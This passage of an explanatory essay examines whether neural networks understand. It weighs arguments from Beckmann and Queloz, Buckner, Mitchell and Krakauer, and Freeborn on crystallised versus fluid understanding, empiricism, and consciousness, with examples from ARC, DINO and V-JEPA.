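People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and tend to look for a few principles that explain many facts. They consider this a reason to trust human understanding more. The difference may be one of degree, since people often fail to override their shortcuts. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a model will apply a principle everywhere just because researchers have found it in the model's weights.

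Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet see language models as collections of stored program templates. Beckmann and Queloz answer that a template can still capture a principle. They call this "crystallised" understanding, and reserve "fluid" for finding a new principle while solving a problem. These match the two senses of "figuring out". The addition network learned the rule during training and then applied it, whereas a fluid system would find the rule during use.

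Their main test of fluid understanding is ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. They wrote that language models usually did poorly on it, but later models have scored much higher on the first version of the test. A high score alone doesn't show whether a model inferred each rule from the examples alone or had learned similar rules in training.

### Does some of it have to be built in?

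Buckner argues that neural networks support empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience. Empiricists such as John Locke had trouble explaining how people get a general idea of a triangle, since every triangle they see has a particular shape. Buckner thinks convolutional networks show how this could work. Each layer discards some variation in position, angle or lighting, until the network represents different views of the same kind of thing in similar ways.

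DINO supports part of this, because its activations for pictures of the same kind of thing are close together even though it trained without labels. V-JEPA extends the case to physics. The Decoder reports that its results challenge the assumption that systems need pre-programmed "core knowledge" of physical laws, and describes them as a step towards "a real understanding of the world". The results support the first claim better than the second. V-JEPA learned some regularities without built-in laws, but its scores do not show how far those regularities extend.

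Critics of empiricism reply that experience has to be organised by something that does not itself come from experience. *What Are Lacking in Sora and V-JEPA's World Models?* takes this argument from Immanuel Kant. It sets out three components that a coherent model of the world requires, and argues that neither V-JEPA nor OpenAI's video generator Sora has everything genuine understanding requires. But a network's design already organises its input. Convolution, for example, treats neighbouring pixels as related. Buckner's empiricism allows for general-purpose faculties of this kind, so the disagreement is about how much must be built in and how specific it has to be.

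### A divided field

Researchers were split on these questions before most of today's models existed. In a survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power, while 49% disagreed (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*).

Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are compact models of what causes what. They compare its development to astronomy's progress from Ptolemy's many circles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's account of gravity. They argue that current AI systems rely much more on huge numbers of statistical correlations, and warn that tests designed for people may not work for machines that can exploit correlations no person would notice. A later example is the text-only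 model that beat radiologists on questions about chest X-rays without receiving any X-rays.

However, they leave open the possibility that machines can understand. They ask whether statistical correlations on a large enough scale might produce a new, nonhuman form of understanding, which would make "competence without comprehension" the wrong description. Accepting such a form would avoid making human thought the only standard, but it could also make it meaningless to say that a machine understands, because Block's table would qualify too if any successful use of correlations counted as a new kind of understanding.

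In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) proposes that a system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate internal model that follows real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing itself, and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but generally fall short of ideal scientific understanding, a claim he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. The name recalls the fractured representations that Kumar and colleagues found in a network that drew a skull. An internal model can still support good predictions without being well organised.

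By this definition, the case for DINO depends on whether its activations follow the boundaries of objects in a wide range of photographs, including those where the object is small, blurred or off-centre. The definition also allows a model to understand one property but not another. For example, a video generator might understand where objects are in a scene but not how they fall.

### Understanding and conscious experience

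None of these definitions refers to conscious experience, such as what it is like to see a dog. Most researchers who say that a network understands something are describing its abilities or internal structure, and a network could have both without being conscious. Showing that a network tracks a hidden ball therefore provides no evidence that it is conscious.

Some philosophers deny that understanding can be separated from consciousness. Searle came to hold that a mental state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become conscious, so a system incapable of consciousness could not understand anything. Chen, Grimm and colleagues note that earlier writers on understanding tended to dismiss such a requirement, but that more recent ones have suggested that the conscious experience of imagining is essential. In their example, someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the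 size of the Earth seems to understand this more deeply after seeing the two to scale as a bowling ball and a peppercorn.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because the picture also improves what the person can do. Someone who has seen the bowling ball and the peppercorn can immediately judge how many Earths would fit across the Sun, and would notice if a textbook drew them the wrong size. An account based on abilities can explain this difference without mentioning experience. Anyone who thinks the experience itself matters would have to show that something is still missing when two people can do exactly the same things but only one of them pictures the scene. No probe or intervention could show whether a network has that missing part, because these methods test what information the network contains and how that information is used.
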